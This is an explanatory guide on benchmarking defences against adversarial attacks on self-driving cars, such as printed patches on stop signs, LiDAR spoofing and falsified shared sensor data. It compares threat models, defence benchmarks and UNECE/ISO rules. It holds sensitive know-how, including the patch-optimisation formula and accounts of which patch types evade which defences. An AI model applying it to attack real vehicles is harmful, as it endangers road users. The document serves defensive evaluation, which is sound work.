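# How to benchmark defences against attacks on self-driving cars

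## Driving systems, attacks on them and defences

Software steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car, or automated vehicle, using data from cameras and other sensors. Much of this software consists of neural networks, and since 2017 researchers have found many ways to make them fail, such as putting printed stickers on stop signs and aiming lasers at sensors. An attack is a deliberate change to a vehicle's surroundings, sensors, data or traffic that is intended to make it drive wrongly. A defence is a component or training method meant to prevent an attack, detect it or limit its effect. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) reviewed 237 papers, of which 115 propose, test or survey defences. A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing defences. Knowing where an attack affects the driving system and what each kind of defence relies on helps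 in designing a benchmark or reading its results.

### One camera frame through a modular system

In a modular driving system, separate programs handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and each works from the output of the one before. A car approaching a stop sign at 30 km/h with a camera that delivers 20 frames a second moves about 40 centimetres between frames. Each frame goes first to the object detector, a neural network that outputs boxes around the objects in the image, each with a class ("stop sign", "pedestrian") and a confidence. YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, computes candidate boxes on a dense grid across the image. Every candidate has an objectness score, for whether the box contains an object, and a score for each class. The confidence is the objectness multiplied by the highest class score. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo et al., 2026) drops every candidate with a confidence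 under 0.3, a common setting, and then removes boxes that overlap one with higher confidence. With an objectness of 0.9 and a stop-sign score of 0.8, the sign has a confidence of 0.72 and passes the threshold. If something on the sign lowers the objectness to 0.3, the confidence falls to 0.24 and the detector doesn't report the sign in that frame.

Missing an object in a single frame rarely matters, because a tracker links detections from frame to frame. It commonly uses a Kalman filter, which estimates each object's position, size and rates of change, and extrapolates them when a detection is missing. A prediction program then estimates where other road users, such as a lorry on the cross street, will be a few seconds later. A localisation program works out the car's own position, and the planner uses all of this to produce a trajectory, such as one that stops the car before a stop line.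 The controller turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. For stop-sign tests, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, assembled such a chain from a Kalman-filter tracker, the lane-following planner of Baidu's Apollo driving system and two classic controllers, one for speed and one for steering. Braking changes the position from which the camera takes its next frame, and the loop starts again.

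Many modular systems add other sensors. LiDAR measures distance by timing laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. Radar measures range and speed with radio waves. It works in fog and rain but has a coarser resolution than LiDAR. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on perception, distinguishes early fusion from late fusion. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data before a network extracts features from them, while late fusion matches the boxes produced by separate detectors.

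An error at the start of this chain can change as it passes through later modules. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced injected errors from module to module. A tracker can turn an intermittent false detection into a continuous one, and a predictor can carry a distant error into the car's path. Fusion can suppress an error present in only one sensor, or pass it on if that sensor dominates.

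### Systems that learn the whole task

An end-to-end system replaces most of the chain of modules with one network that maps sensor data to driving. The motive, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is that later stages in a chain amplify perception errors, and hand-written interfaces break down in unusual scenes. The network may output a list of waypoints, a profile of speed and curvature over the next seconds, or steering, throttle and brake values directly. Engineers can see less of how it reaches that output, because it need not produce a list of objects along the way.

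Vision-language-action models, the newer variant, join a model trained on images and text to a part that outputs actions, so they can take instructions in words and produce text about the scene. A prominent example is NVIDIA's Alpamayo. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how it takes images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. One network first generates a written "chain of causation", which links a driving decision to its causes. A second network, with access to the first one's internal state, then refines random noise step by step into acceleration and curvature values, which give the trajectory. In other designs, a slow language model guides a conventional planner, which does the driving.

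Without a list of detections to score, the test has to judge the trajectory or the motion of the car. An attack can also corrupt the written reasoning, and text that mentions a stop sign is poor evidence that the car will stop. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to bring the written reasoning into line with the manoeuvre, but agreement in ordinary traffic does not guarantee agreement under attack.

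### Patches and sensor attacks

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern whose colours an attacker has computed to make a vision model err. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed a sticker and laid it on a table next to a banana, whereupon an image classifier reported a toaster with 99% confidence. The computation starts from any pattern, pastes it into a training image, works out how the model's output would change with the colour of each pixel, shifts the colours a little in the harmful direction and repeats. If the pattern always sat at the same place and size, it would stop working as soon as the camera moved. The attacker therefore draws a new size, angle and position at random for each step, and often a new brightness too. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named this method Expectation over Transformation.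 For a patch that should hide an object from a detector, it amounts to the following, adapted from the version in Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*:

$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T}\big[\,L\big(f(A(x,p,t))\big)\,\big]+\lambda\,S(p)$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $x$ an image from a collection of scenes $X$, and $t$ a random combination of size, angle and light from a range $T$. The function $A$ pastes the transformed patch into the image, $f$ is the detector, $L$ is the confidence with which $f$ still detects the object, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many draws. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the patch smooth by penalising abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels.

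The patch's effect depends on the range $T$. Wu and colleagues fixed a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove towards it from 20 metres. Between 20 and 12 metres the patch had no effect on an undefended detector. It hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4, but in only 46% closer than that, because close-ups had been rare in the optimisation. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports the same pattern in digital reconstructions of real scenes, where a patch that worked from the view for which the attacker had computed it often stopped working outside a narrow range of angles and distances.

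An attacker needs access to the model's internals to work out the effect of each pixel. An attack made with this access is called white-box, and one made without it is called black-box. In one black-box attack, Brown and colleagues computed a patch on four classifiers and tried it on a fifth. This approach works to the extent that different networks share weaknesses.

Sensor attacks falsify the measurement itself, unlike patches, which the camera records accurately and the network then misinterprets. In LiDAR spoofing, the attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor, which registers them as echoes of its own pulses and adds false points to the cloud. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out that this requires no contact with the sensor and no interference with the data processing behind it, which makes the attack hard to notice. A cruder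 attack, the subject of *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), floods the receiver with pulses at a far higher rate than the LiDAR's own and reduces the cloud to near-random noise. Zhang and colleagues judge it still difficult to place a fake object within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR, but they describe how a fake vehicle farther away, if it moves plausibly over many frames, can lead the predictor to forecast a collision and the planner to brake hard. Some attacks have features of both sensor attacks and patches. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe GhostStripe, which uses flickering LEDs to make a camera that exposes its image row by row record stripes across a traffic sign that people can't see.

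### What each kind of defence relies on

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with correct labels, to the detector's training data. It adds no delay on the road, since the detector runs as before. It relies on future attacks resembling the ones in the training set.

Other defences leave the detector unchanged and clean its input. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and Local Gradient Smoothing flattens areas where the colours change sharply. Both assume that filtering removes the detail that makes the patch harmful but keeps the detail the detector needs. More selective defences locate the patch and mask it. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a second network to outline suspicious regions, while Jedi looks for areas of unusually high entropy (roughly, visual disorder). These methods assume that a patch looks different from the rest of the scene, so smooth, irregular or natural-looking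 patches are harder for them to find.

Consistency checks compare one piece of evidence with another. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) checks the position computed from LiDAR against the one computed from inertial sensors, which a laser cannot reach. Other checks compare evidence over time. In one version of AdROD, a tracker raises an alarm when a sign vanishes from one frame to the next and stays missing for three frames without having shrunk or slid out of view. These checks rely on the attacker leaving some sensor or some moment untouched, but Gupta and Passerone report an attack that places false LiDAR points so that they agree with the camera image. AdROD's check over time also needs the detector to have found the sign at least once.

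Randomised ensembles leave the attacker no fixed detector to target. For every frame, the other version of AdROD uses fresh random numbers to generate ten slightly different detectors, gives each a differently scrambled copy of the image and merges their results. This assumes that the attacker cannot know the random numbers and that a patch computed against some detectors will work poorly on others. An attacker who knows the design can still compute a patch against detectors generated in the same way, so a test has to include that case.

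Certified defences come with a proof, which holds only for patches within a preset size and number. *PatchCleanser* (2021) is a certified defence for image classifiers. ObjectSeeker covers one part of the image after another and runs the detector on each masked copy, so that a small enough patch is completely hidden in at least one copy. Exhaustive masking is slow. Wu and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker took almost 97 times as long to run as the detector alone.

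### What a benchmark fixes

Results come at two levels. A component-level result measures one part of the driving system, such as the share of frames in which the detector misses a stop sign. A vehicle-level result measures what the car does, such as whether it passes the stop line. An attack can have a high success rate at the component level without changing what the car does. Wang and colleagues tested a well-known patch attack that had an average success rate of 71% against one YOLO detector, yet the simulated car stopped correctly in all ten runs at each of three speeds. Part of the explanation is that this detector misses many signs even without the patch. The 71% is the average miss rate over nine distance bands out to 45 metres, and the same average for a clean sign is 66%, because the detector finds no stop signs beyond 20 metres.

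The level of a result depends partly on whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the system's actions do not change what it senses next. The tester plays back recorded images, so the next frame is the same whether or not the software brakes. In a closed-loop test, on a track or in a simulator, braking changes the next frame, so only this type of test can show whether a late detection still leaves room to stop.

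A benchmark makes results comparable by fixing the choices that otherwise differ from study to study. It specifies the driving systems or detectors under test, the attacks, the conditions (road, traffic, weather, light and speed) and the metrics. It also sets rules, such as which attacks the developers of a defence may see beforehand and whether they may retune it between tests. Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark for patch defences in pedestrian detection after finding that earlier studies differed in their parameters, attacks and patch placement. They tested 11 defences on 11 detectors against patches from 13 attack methods, using 94,000 images with a fixed split between training and testing. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of driving-AI security, noted that vehicle-level results can be compared only if they use the same scenario and calculate the metric in the same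 way.

Without such fixed choices, a defence can look excellent or useless depending on what the tester chooses. Wu and colleagues tested several defences against patches on four kinds of object. A detector adversarially trained on patched stop signs missed them in 9% to 19% of frames, but it failed on 50% to 61% of patched cars. On people with square patches, it failed 65% of the time, more often than the undefended detector (59%). SAC cut the success rate of those square patches from 59% to 12%, but on stop signs all four patches succeeded exactly as often as they did with no defence.

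AdROD's results vary in the same way. On the private road, with the team's own camera, the ten-detector version limited the patch to a success rate of 2.5%. In a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, a wide-angle camera made the sign smaller in the image, so the team computed two new patches. These had success rates of 22% and 31% against the same defence. Each figure applies to the patch, camera, road and speed used in that test, not to the defence in general.

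## Stating which attacks the defence must withstand

A test team starts with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The threat model determines which failures count against the defence, so each part of it has to be specific enough to build a test from. Two teams could build very different tests from "The attacker can place a patch near the road", because it doesn't specify the number, size or location of the patches. A more specific version would be "One printed patch of at most 30 by 30 centimetres, on the face of the sign".

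### The entries of a threat model

A statement of which attacks the defence must withstand starts with the attacker's goal. Some of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed are meant to cause a collision, for instance by hiding the car ahead. Others are meant to cause a traffic violation, such as running a stop sign, or to block the vehicle with a false obstacle or a traffic light that always looks red. An attacker may also want to slow or crash a module so that its results arrive too late. None of the 53 papers in the 2022 survey presented an attack with this goal, but some defences may make one possible. One version of AdROD runs extra detectors after its tracker raises an alarm, so an attacker might trigger alarms to slow the car's perception.

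What the attacker alters (the means) has to match what the attacker can reach (the access). Sticking a printed patch on a road sign requires a few minutes at the sign, while changing pixels inside the car's computer requires a break-in.

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" rarely describe an attacker's knowledge in enough detail. Shen and colleagues add a grey-box level for attackers who lack the model's weights but can see, for example, its confidence scores. The threat model should also state what the attacker knows about each part of the defended car. An attacker may have downloaded the detector but know nothing about the defence, or know both but not the controller.

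The timing of an attack covers both preparation and the attack itself. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) drove each target system through the chosen place several times in the CARLA simulator and recorded its camera images before computing a patch. An attacker on a real street would need a similar car or a good imitation of its camera. A patch stays the same as the car approaches, but an attacker with a projector can wait for the right moment. Wong and colleagues call their patches "non-adaptive" because nobody changes them after placement. More commonly, "adaptive" means that the attacker designed the attack to beat a particular defence, so a fixed patch can also be adaptive.

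Physical limits on the attacker keep the attack from becoming trivial. An attacker who may cover the whole sign doesn't need to exploit a weakness in a neural network, and no camera defence could help. Simulators make it easy to break such limits by accident. CARLA's daylight bleached the colours of Wong and colleagues' patches, so the team switched off lighting effects on the patches and made the patches emit their own colours, which paper can't do.

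The last entry defines a successful attack. Wu and colleagues count a frame as a success for the attacker if no box overlaps the object, the class is wrong or the box fits the object poorly. In their driving simulations, they classify each run as a safe stop before the line, a marginal stop on or slightly beyond it, or a missed stop. The team has to decide before the first run which of these events it will count as successful attacks, and whether a marginal stop is a failure of the defence.

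### Three recent threat models compared

Wu and colleagues defend an object detector. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack detector for end-to-end driving systems that compares the images from three overlapping cameras, and each set of images with the previous set. Wong and colleagues tested attacks on three complete driving systems but proposed no defence. The threat models in these three papers differ in almost every entry.

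| Entry | Wu and colleagues | Sahu and colleagues | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the detector fail on a real object | Disrupt driving in any way | Stop the car or push it out of its lane |
| Means | Visible patterns on or near the object, or projected onto it | Blur caused by sound waves, electromagnetic interference, false objects added to the image data | A printed patch |
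| Access | The car's surroundings, not its image data | Camera images, no other sensor | A public place on the car's route, no GPS or LiDAR data |
| Knowledge | Weak attacker: the undefended detector. Strong attacker: everything except the random numbers drawn while driving | No queries and no model access, but substitute models allowed | Weights of the camera model, but not the other sensor inputs, controller or rules |
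| Timing | Not specified | Every time step or at intervals | Fixed once placed |
| Physical limits | No arbitrary change to every pixel | For false objects, a cap on the change to each pixel | Printable, no need to escape notice |
| Success | Object missed, misclassified or badly located in a frame | No single event; route completion and infractions | Route not completed, or lane infraction |

In Wu and colleagues' threat model, the strong attacker knows everything about the system except its secret random numbers. This follows Shannon's maxim, a long-standing rule in security that defenders should assume the enemy knows the system. It is reasonable to assume that someone who prints a patch days in advance doesn't know the random numbers, but the assumption would fail if malware in the car could read or predict them.

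Sahu and colleagues' threat model is harder to match to a single attacker. Someone without access to the driving model could plausibly carry out the sound and interference attacks. But the third attack adds false objects to the digital images, and an intruder who can write into a car's image data can probably copy the model too. Sahu and colleagues also argue that attacks aimed at a detector like theirs may be infeasible because of the computation required. That argument is reasonable for an attack computed while the car drives past, but weak for a printed patch, which an attacker can refine for weeks.

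A defence can pass under one of these threat models and fail under another. AD2's detector labels its input as clean or as one of the three attacks that Sahu and colleagues used against the driving systems. A patch glued to a sign is a real object that every camera sees in the same place, so there is little reason to expect that comparing images would reveal it. Whether a defence works also depends on how the car responds to an alarm. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the car could make a safe halt, which would protect it from an attacker who wants a crash. Under Wong and colleagues' threat model, stopping the car is one of the attacker's goals, so the attacker could achieve it just by setting off the alarm.

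AdROD has a similar limit. It recovers real objects that a patch has hidden, but Wu and colleagues state that it doesn't address fake ones, such as a projected phantom sign. It keeps some weak detections on which its randomly generated detectors disagree, which could make matters worse when an attacker wants the car to brake for an object that isn't there.

The entry on attacker knowledge can also cover parts of the car other than the defence. Wong and colleagues found that GPS-based rules and controllers cancelled many of the wrong steering predictions caused by their adversarial patches. They propose that threat models state what the attacker knows about these modules. Without this information, evaluators may credit a defence with protection that came from the controller, or miss an attack designed to get past both the defence and the controller.

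### What the attacker chooses and what is left to chance

An attacker picks the pattern and the place. Nobody picks the cloud cover, and the attacker rarely controls how fast the next car will arrive or whether a lorry will be crossing. The two kinds of factor need different treatment in the results. For the attacker's choices, the relevant figure is the worst case, since a competent attacker will look for it. For chance factors it is the average over conditions as they occur on the road. Together they give

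$$R=\max_{a\in A}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,s(a,c)\,\big]$$

where $a$ is one combination of choices from the set $A$ that the threat model allows, and $c$ is a combination of chance conditions drawn from their distribution $C$. The value of $s$ is 1 if the success event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. $R$ is then the success rate of the best permitted attack. A team can try only some of the attacks in $A$, and the true success rate of the best one it tries can't exceed $R$.

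Suppose a patch succeeds in 5%, 5%, 10% and 60% of runs at four positions on a sign. The average is 20%, but an attacker who has tried all four will use the last and succeed in 60% of runs, so reporting the average would understate the danger. An average is the right figure for factors the attacker can't control. If a patch works in 60% of runs in low sun and 5% otherwise, and a tenth of driving happens in low sun, its overall success rate is 10.5%. Reporting 60% would exaggerate the danger, unless the attacker can choose to put the patch up only in low sun.

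A benchmark should specify attack locations with the same care. In Wong and colleagues' analysis, GPS-based rules alone made steering attacks on one driving system impossible in at least 30% of locations in a simulated town. An average over random locations would include these places, which an attacker would avoid. The attacker also has some control over approach speed, since choosing a sign on a fast road determines the range of speeds there.

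In the formula, the maximum is outside the average because the attacker chooses a patch before knowing what traffic will come. An attacker who watches the junction and switches on a projector when a lorry appears chooses after seeing the conditions. For that attacker, the maximum goes inside the average, and $R$ either rises or stays the same.

### What vehicle cybersecurity rules require

In many countries, manufacturers already have to assess threats before they can sell a car. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets the cybersecurity conditions for approving a vehicle type in *UN Regulation No. 155* (consolidated text, January 2025). The regulation requires manufacturers to consider every threat listed in its Annex 5 and "any other relevant risk". The listed threats involve company servers, communication channels, software updates, people tricked into helping an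 attacker, external connections such as USB ports, and the vehicle's data and code.

No entry mentions adversarial patches or any other attack on a machine-learning model. The closest entries cover spoofed messages (including false satellite-navigation signals), interference with wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by using a magnet on a gearbox sensor. Most of the listed countermeasures suit computer networks. Digital signatures, for example, can authenticate a radio message but not the light reflected from a road sign. One suggested countermeasure, comparing data from different sources, does resemble the consistency checks used against sensor attacks.

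The regulation requires the manufacturer to carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of the security measures before approval. The approval authority, alone or with the manufacturer, must also test a sample of those measures on a vehicle, chosen mainly from those that address risks rated high. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer's testing was inadequate. UNECE prescribes no test of attacks on the AI itself, no number of runs and no pass mark. If a manufacturer's assessment identifies patches as a risk, the manufacturer must protect the car against them and test that protection. The amendments under consideration at the UN working party's September 2026 session, as listed by the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs, concern other matters, such as vehicles built in several stages and separate approval of components.

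ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), better known as ISO/SAE 21434, is a voluntary standard for the engineering work behind such an assessment. It includes methods for analysing threats and a clause on vehicle-level validation, but it "does not prescribe specific technology or solutions". Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, describes its requirements for verification and validation as "very high-level". A technical report meant to expand on them, then due in early 2026, was to contain only guidance. According to Packt's *Validation testing*, validation usually means penetration testing, in which testers look for unknown weaknesses and try to break in. This can expose a flaw without measuring how often an attack works on different roads and in different weather.

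The standard will stay general for some time. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status*, expected work on the second edition to begin in 2026 and take at least three years. However, "targeted attack feasibility", an idea from the companion documents, would suit a benchmark. Wooderson describes it as a rating of how feasible an attack should still be once the protection is in place. Stating this target before the test would let the team judge the result against it.

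### A threat model for a stop-sign defence

Suppose a team wants to test a program that searches each camera frame for patch-like areas and masks them before the frame reaches the object detector. The car has a modular driving system and one forward camera. Its map doesn't include stop signs, so the car will stop for a sign only if the detector finds it. The team might write the following threat model, though another team could choose different numbers.

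- Goal: make the car run a stop sign.
- Means: one or two flat patches, printed on paper or vinyl.
- Access: the attacker can reach the front of any stop sign on a public road where the car is designed to drive, but not the car, its software or its image data.
- Knowledge: the team tests three levels. At the first, the attacker has no access to the car's models and computes the patch on other detectors. At the second, the attacker has the car's detector but doesn't know about the defence. At the third, the attacker has both, including the defence's weights and thresholds. The masking program uses no random numbers, so nothing about it stays secret.
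- Timing: the patches go up before the car arrives, remain for several days and don't change.
- Physical limits: together the patches cover at most a fifth of the sign's face, use printable colours and leave the word STOP legible to people.
- Success event: any part of the car crosses the stop line before the car has come to a standstill.

By this definition, the attack succeeds even if the car stops just past the line. The team also logs the car's distance from the line, to distinguish a car that stopped 20 centimetres too late from one that never braked. It logs collisions too, though these depend on whether someone is crossing. Because detectors also miss some clean signs, the team repeats the runs without a patch.

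The attacker chooses the junction, the pattern and its position on the sign, but does not control approach speed, other traffic or weather. The attacker cannot choose the daylight either, because the patches stay up for days. This threat model excludes projected light, false signs and attacks on the camera itself, so a good result would not be evidence of protection against them.

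## Choosing a varied set of attacks

Even a narrow threat model permits more attacks than a team can test. The stop-sign threat model allows any printable pattern that covers up to a fifth of the sign's face. If the few patterns the team tries are alike, a defence that stops one will probably stop the others, and its score will be a poor guide to how it handles a different kind of patch. The choice of attacks can also change which of two defences scores higher.

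### Five attacks on one camera feed

*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested four defences against five attacks on three neural networks that compute a steering angle from a front-camera image. Each attack slightly changes the image's pixels before the network receives it. An attack counts as successful if the steering output moves by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. IT-FGSM and Opt compute a new change for every image, IT-FGSM in five steps and Opt in up to 100. AdvGAN trains a second network to generate the changes. Opt_uni and AdvGAN_uni each produce a single fixed change, which the attacker adds to every image. With full access to the driving models, IT-FGSM succeeded on 16% to 59% of images, depending on the model, and each of the other attacks succeeded on more than 90%.

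Deng and colleagues concluded that none of the four defences they tested protected adequately against all five attacks. Adversarial training on IT-FGSM cut that attack's success rate on one model from 59% to 39%, but the two fixed changes still succeeded at least 99% of the time on the same model, even after it was trained on them. Defensive distillation, which trains a new network to reproduce the outputs and internal signals of the old one, helped against IT-FGSM and Opt but not against the other three attacks. A load monitor watched the graphics processor for unexpected work. IT-FGSM and Opt raised memory use on one model by about half, but a fixed change, which needs no computation while the car drives, added less than 3%. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours or smooths the image, and raises an alarm if the steering output then changes too much. It detected 78% of attacks,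 with false alarms on 5% of clean images. A stricter threshold caught nearly all attacks but also flagged 40% of clean images.

If the study had included only IT-FGSM and Opt, the load monitor would have looked like a strong defence. But all five attacks require malware that rewrites the camera image inside the car. An attacker computes a printed patch days earlier on another computer, so the monitor would have nothing to detect. A test needs to vary both how the attacker computes the change and how the change reaches the driving model, and the study varied only the first.

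### A benchmark with 94 types of patch

Zheng and colleagues varied the attack much more, though they kept to patches. Their pedestrian benchmark, APDE (Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation), contains 94 types of patch from 13 attack methods. They computed each patch with full access to one of 11 detectors and pasted it into photographs from two public collections, INRIA-Person and MS COCO. Of the resulting 94,000 images, 56,400 are for training and 37,600 for testing. Most of the published comparison concerns patches that hide a person, but the benchmark also covers patches that make a detector report a person who isn't there.

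The 11 defences work in different ways. SAC, PAD, Adyolo and NAPGuard locate the patch with a detection or segmentation network. LGS, Zmask and Jedi look for a property that patches are expected to share, such as abrupt colour changes. DIFFender and NutNet use generative models that learn what ordinary images look like to find areas that don't fit. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker are certified defences, which Zheng and colleagues compared separately because of the limits on their proofs. Against a single patch on the YOLOv3 detector, the certified defences reached an average precision (AP) of about 69, and NutNet reached 87.

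For the other nine defences, the table gives the AP for people under hiding attacks. The mean weights the 11 detectors equally, and the lowest value is the worst result across all attack methods and detectors. Without a defence, the mean AP was 30.74.

| Defence | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 |
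| Adyolo | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 |

PAD beats NAPGuard by only 0.18 points on the mean, but its lowest AP is almost 6 points lower. An attacker who can try several patches and keep the best one would therefore do more damage against PAD, at least if they can also choose the detector.

An attacker can't choose the detector, because the car already has one. PAD's lowest score comes from the CenterNet detector, on which its mean is higher than NAPGuard's (69.03 against 64.00) but its minimum is lower (40.99 against 52.36). PAD is ahead on both figures on DDETR, the detector that gives NAPGuard its lowest score, while NAPGuard is ahead on both on YOLOv4. NutNet leads both columns of the overall table, but its mean on YOLOv7 is 63.66, below the 65.14 that detector achieved with no defence. A team should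 look up the results for its own car's detector, or produce them if nobody has, before it looks at the overall ranking.

Both columns also depend on which patches are in the set. Ten more feeble patches would raise every mean and leave the minimum where it was, and one more strong patch could lower the minimum by 20 points. (How to combine averages and worst cases is a matter for a later section.)

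### Why natural-looking patches get past defences

Most computed patches look like garish noise. GNAP and DM-NAP, two of the attack methods in APDE, instead use an image generator to find a patch that looks like an ordinary picture, such as one of a dog, but still disturbs the detector. Defences improved the AP much less against these patches. SAC added 18.5 AP points against AdvPatch, a standard noisy patch, but only 0.2 against DM-NAP and none against GNAP. NAPGuard added 40.5 points against AdvPatch, 7.8 against GNAP and 2.8 against DM-NAP.

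Zheng and colleagues measured the fine, high-contrast detail in noisy and natural-looking patches and found little difference, although the usual explanation for why defences miss natural-looking patches is that they lack such detail. The two groups did differ in Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images lie in the features that a neural network extracts. The noisy patches were close to one another, and the natural-looking ones were farther away. A defence that has learned from noisy patches what a patch looks like will therefore tend to miss a natural-looking one, however much fine detail it contains.

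The small improvements exaggerate the problem, though, because natural-looking patches are weaker attacks. With no defence, the AP was still 73 under GNAP and 71 under DM-NAP, compared with 34 under AdvPatch, which left too little room for a 40-point improvement under either natural-looking attack. The masks that the defences draw over suspected patches are better evidence. The overlap between SAC's masks and the true patch area was 21% for AdvPatch and 0.07% for GNAP, so SAC did fail to find the GNAP patches. The failure had little effect in this benchmark because the patches did little harm. Missing a stronger patch with the same look would do more harm, so a test should include one if the team can make it.

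Adding more patches of the same kind has a smaller effect. When Zheng and colleagues put three T-SEA patches (another noisy type) in a scene instead of one, PAD's AP on YOLOv3 fell from 87 to 81 and NAPGuard's from 87 to 83.

### Patches left out of training

If unfamiliar patches are the problem, training on more kinds of patch should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on the APDE training images but left out two types, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt. This table gives the AP before and after retraining. The last two rows show how the defences performed on the types omitted from retraining.

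| Patch | SAC | Adyolo | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 57 → 73 | 66 → 72 | 78 → 85 |
| GNAP | 70 → 77 | 73 → 79 | 79 → 85 |
| AdvCloak (left out) | 4 → 71 | 18 → 22 | 52 → 73 |
| AdvTshirt (left out) | 34 → 64 | 8 → 38 | 50 → 71 |

Retraining helped in every case, even against the patch types left out of training, so the benefit of varied training data carries over to some extent. But AP on the left-out types mostly stayed well below AP on familiar ones. NAPGuard scored 85 or more on all five familiar types and 71 to 73 on the two left-out types. Adyolo scored at least 70 on every familiar type, but 22 and 38 on the left-out types. A test on familiar patches alone would have shown retrained Adyolo performing about as well as retrained SAC, and missed a 49-point difference on AdvCloak.

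The paper's headline improvement of 15.09 points is an average over 21 combinations of patch and defence. SAC's improvement against AdvCloak alone accounts for more than a fifth of the total. The two omitted types are also closer to the training data than many unexpected real attacks would be, since they too are computed patches that hide people in photographs. The result can't show how well these defences would work against a projected image or a sticker on a road sign.

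Training on one attack can even make a detector worse against another. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a stop-sign detector on signs with RP2 patterns, which imitate printed stickers. When they attacked it with FGSM, which changes every pixel of the image slightly in a single step, its AP was 40.8, compared with 72.7 for the detector without this training. The training set held only 416 images, and AP might have fallen less with a larger one. A detector trained on a mixture of four attacks reached 88.6 under FGSM, but FGSM was one of the four, and they did not test this detector against an attack outside the mixture.

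### Rankings that change with the attack

The same problem appears beyond patches. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacked four end-to-end planners that score a list of candidate trajectories and pick the highest-scoring one. In the digital attack, an intruder makes slight changes to the front-camera image, recomputed for every frame. In the patch attack, a single pattern, pasted digitally onto a nearby vehicle, has to work in every scene. The table gives the percentage by which each attack reduced each planner's driving score, which combines safety, progress and comfort.

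| Planner | Digital change | Patch, all recordings | Patch, one recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 60.0 | 13.4 | 18.5 |
| GTRS-DP | 80.1 | 2.9 | 15.2 |
| GTRS-Aug | 72.9 | 7.4 | 10.2 |
| GTRS-Dense | 39.8 | 3.3 | 26.2 |

GTRS-DP was the most resistant planner to patches over all recordings and the least resistant to digital changes. On one recording, GTRS-Dense suffered most from the patch, although it had lost little overall. This result is weak evidence, because every collision rate for the recording is a multiple of one twelfth, which suggests that the recording contains only about 12 scenes. The study compares planners without defences, but anyone who added a defence to GTRS-DP and tested it only with patches would see little effect from the attack and might credit the defence with resistance that the planner already had.

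Cars that share sensor data by radio can detect road users hidden from their own sensors, but a dishonest participant can send false data. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents an attack of this kind and a defence, PoseGuard. The attack shifts the apparent position of a real vehicle so that the vehicle seems to enter or leave the victim's lane. PoseGuard compares the shared data around each nearby object with what the other cars report. In simulated data, at a setting that gave false alarms in 5% of clean cases, it detected 82% to 99% of amplified shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres in a single frame, but only 58% to 84% of shifts of at most half a metre repeated over three frames. On real recordings, it detected 49% to 53% of the small repeated shifts.

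The "amplified" attack multiplies its false data by a factor of up to three to outvote honest cars. PoseGuard detects mainly this amplification. It caught 96% to 99% of the full attacks, while CAD, an older defence that compares maps of occupied space, caught 47% to 73%. Against a simpler version without amplification, PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15% and CAD caught 14% to 22%. A tester could therefore make either defence look better by choosing which version to use.

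An attacker would probably choose the simpler version too, because the full attack is more effective against an undefended car but easier to detect. On a perception model called V2VNet, the simpler version moved the vehicle to the intended place in 68% of cases and the full attack in 94%. If detection doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeds, about 58% of the simpler attacks would work without setting off PoseGuard, compared with fewer than 1% of the full ones.

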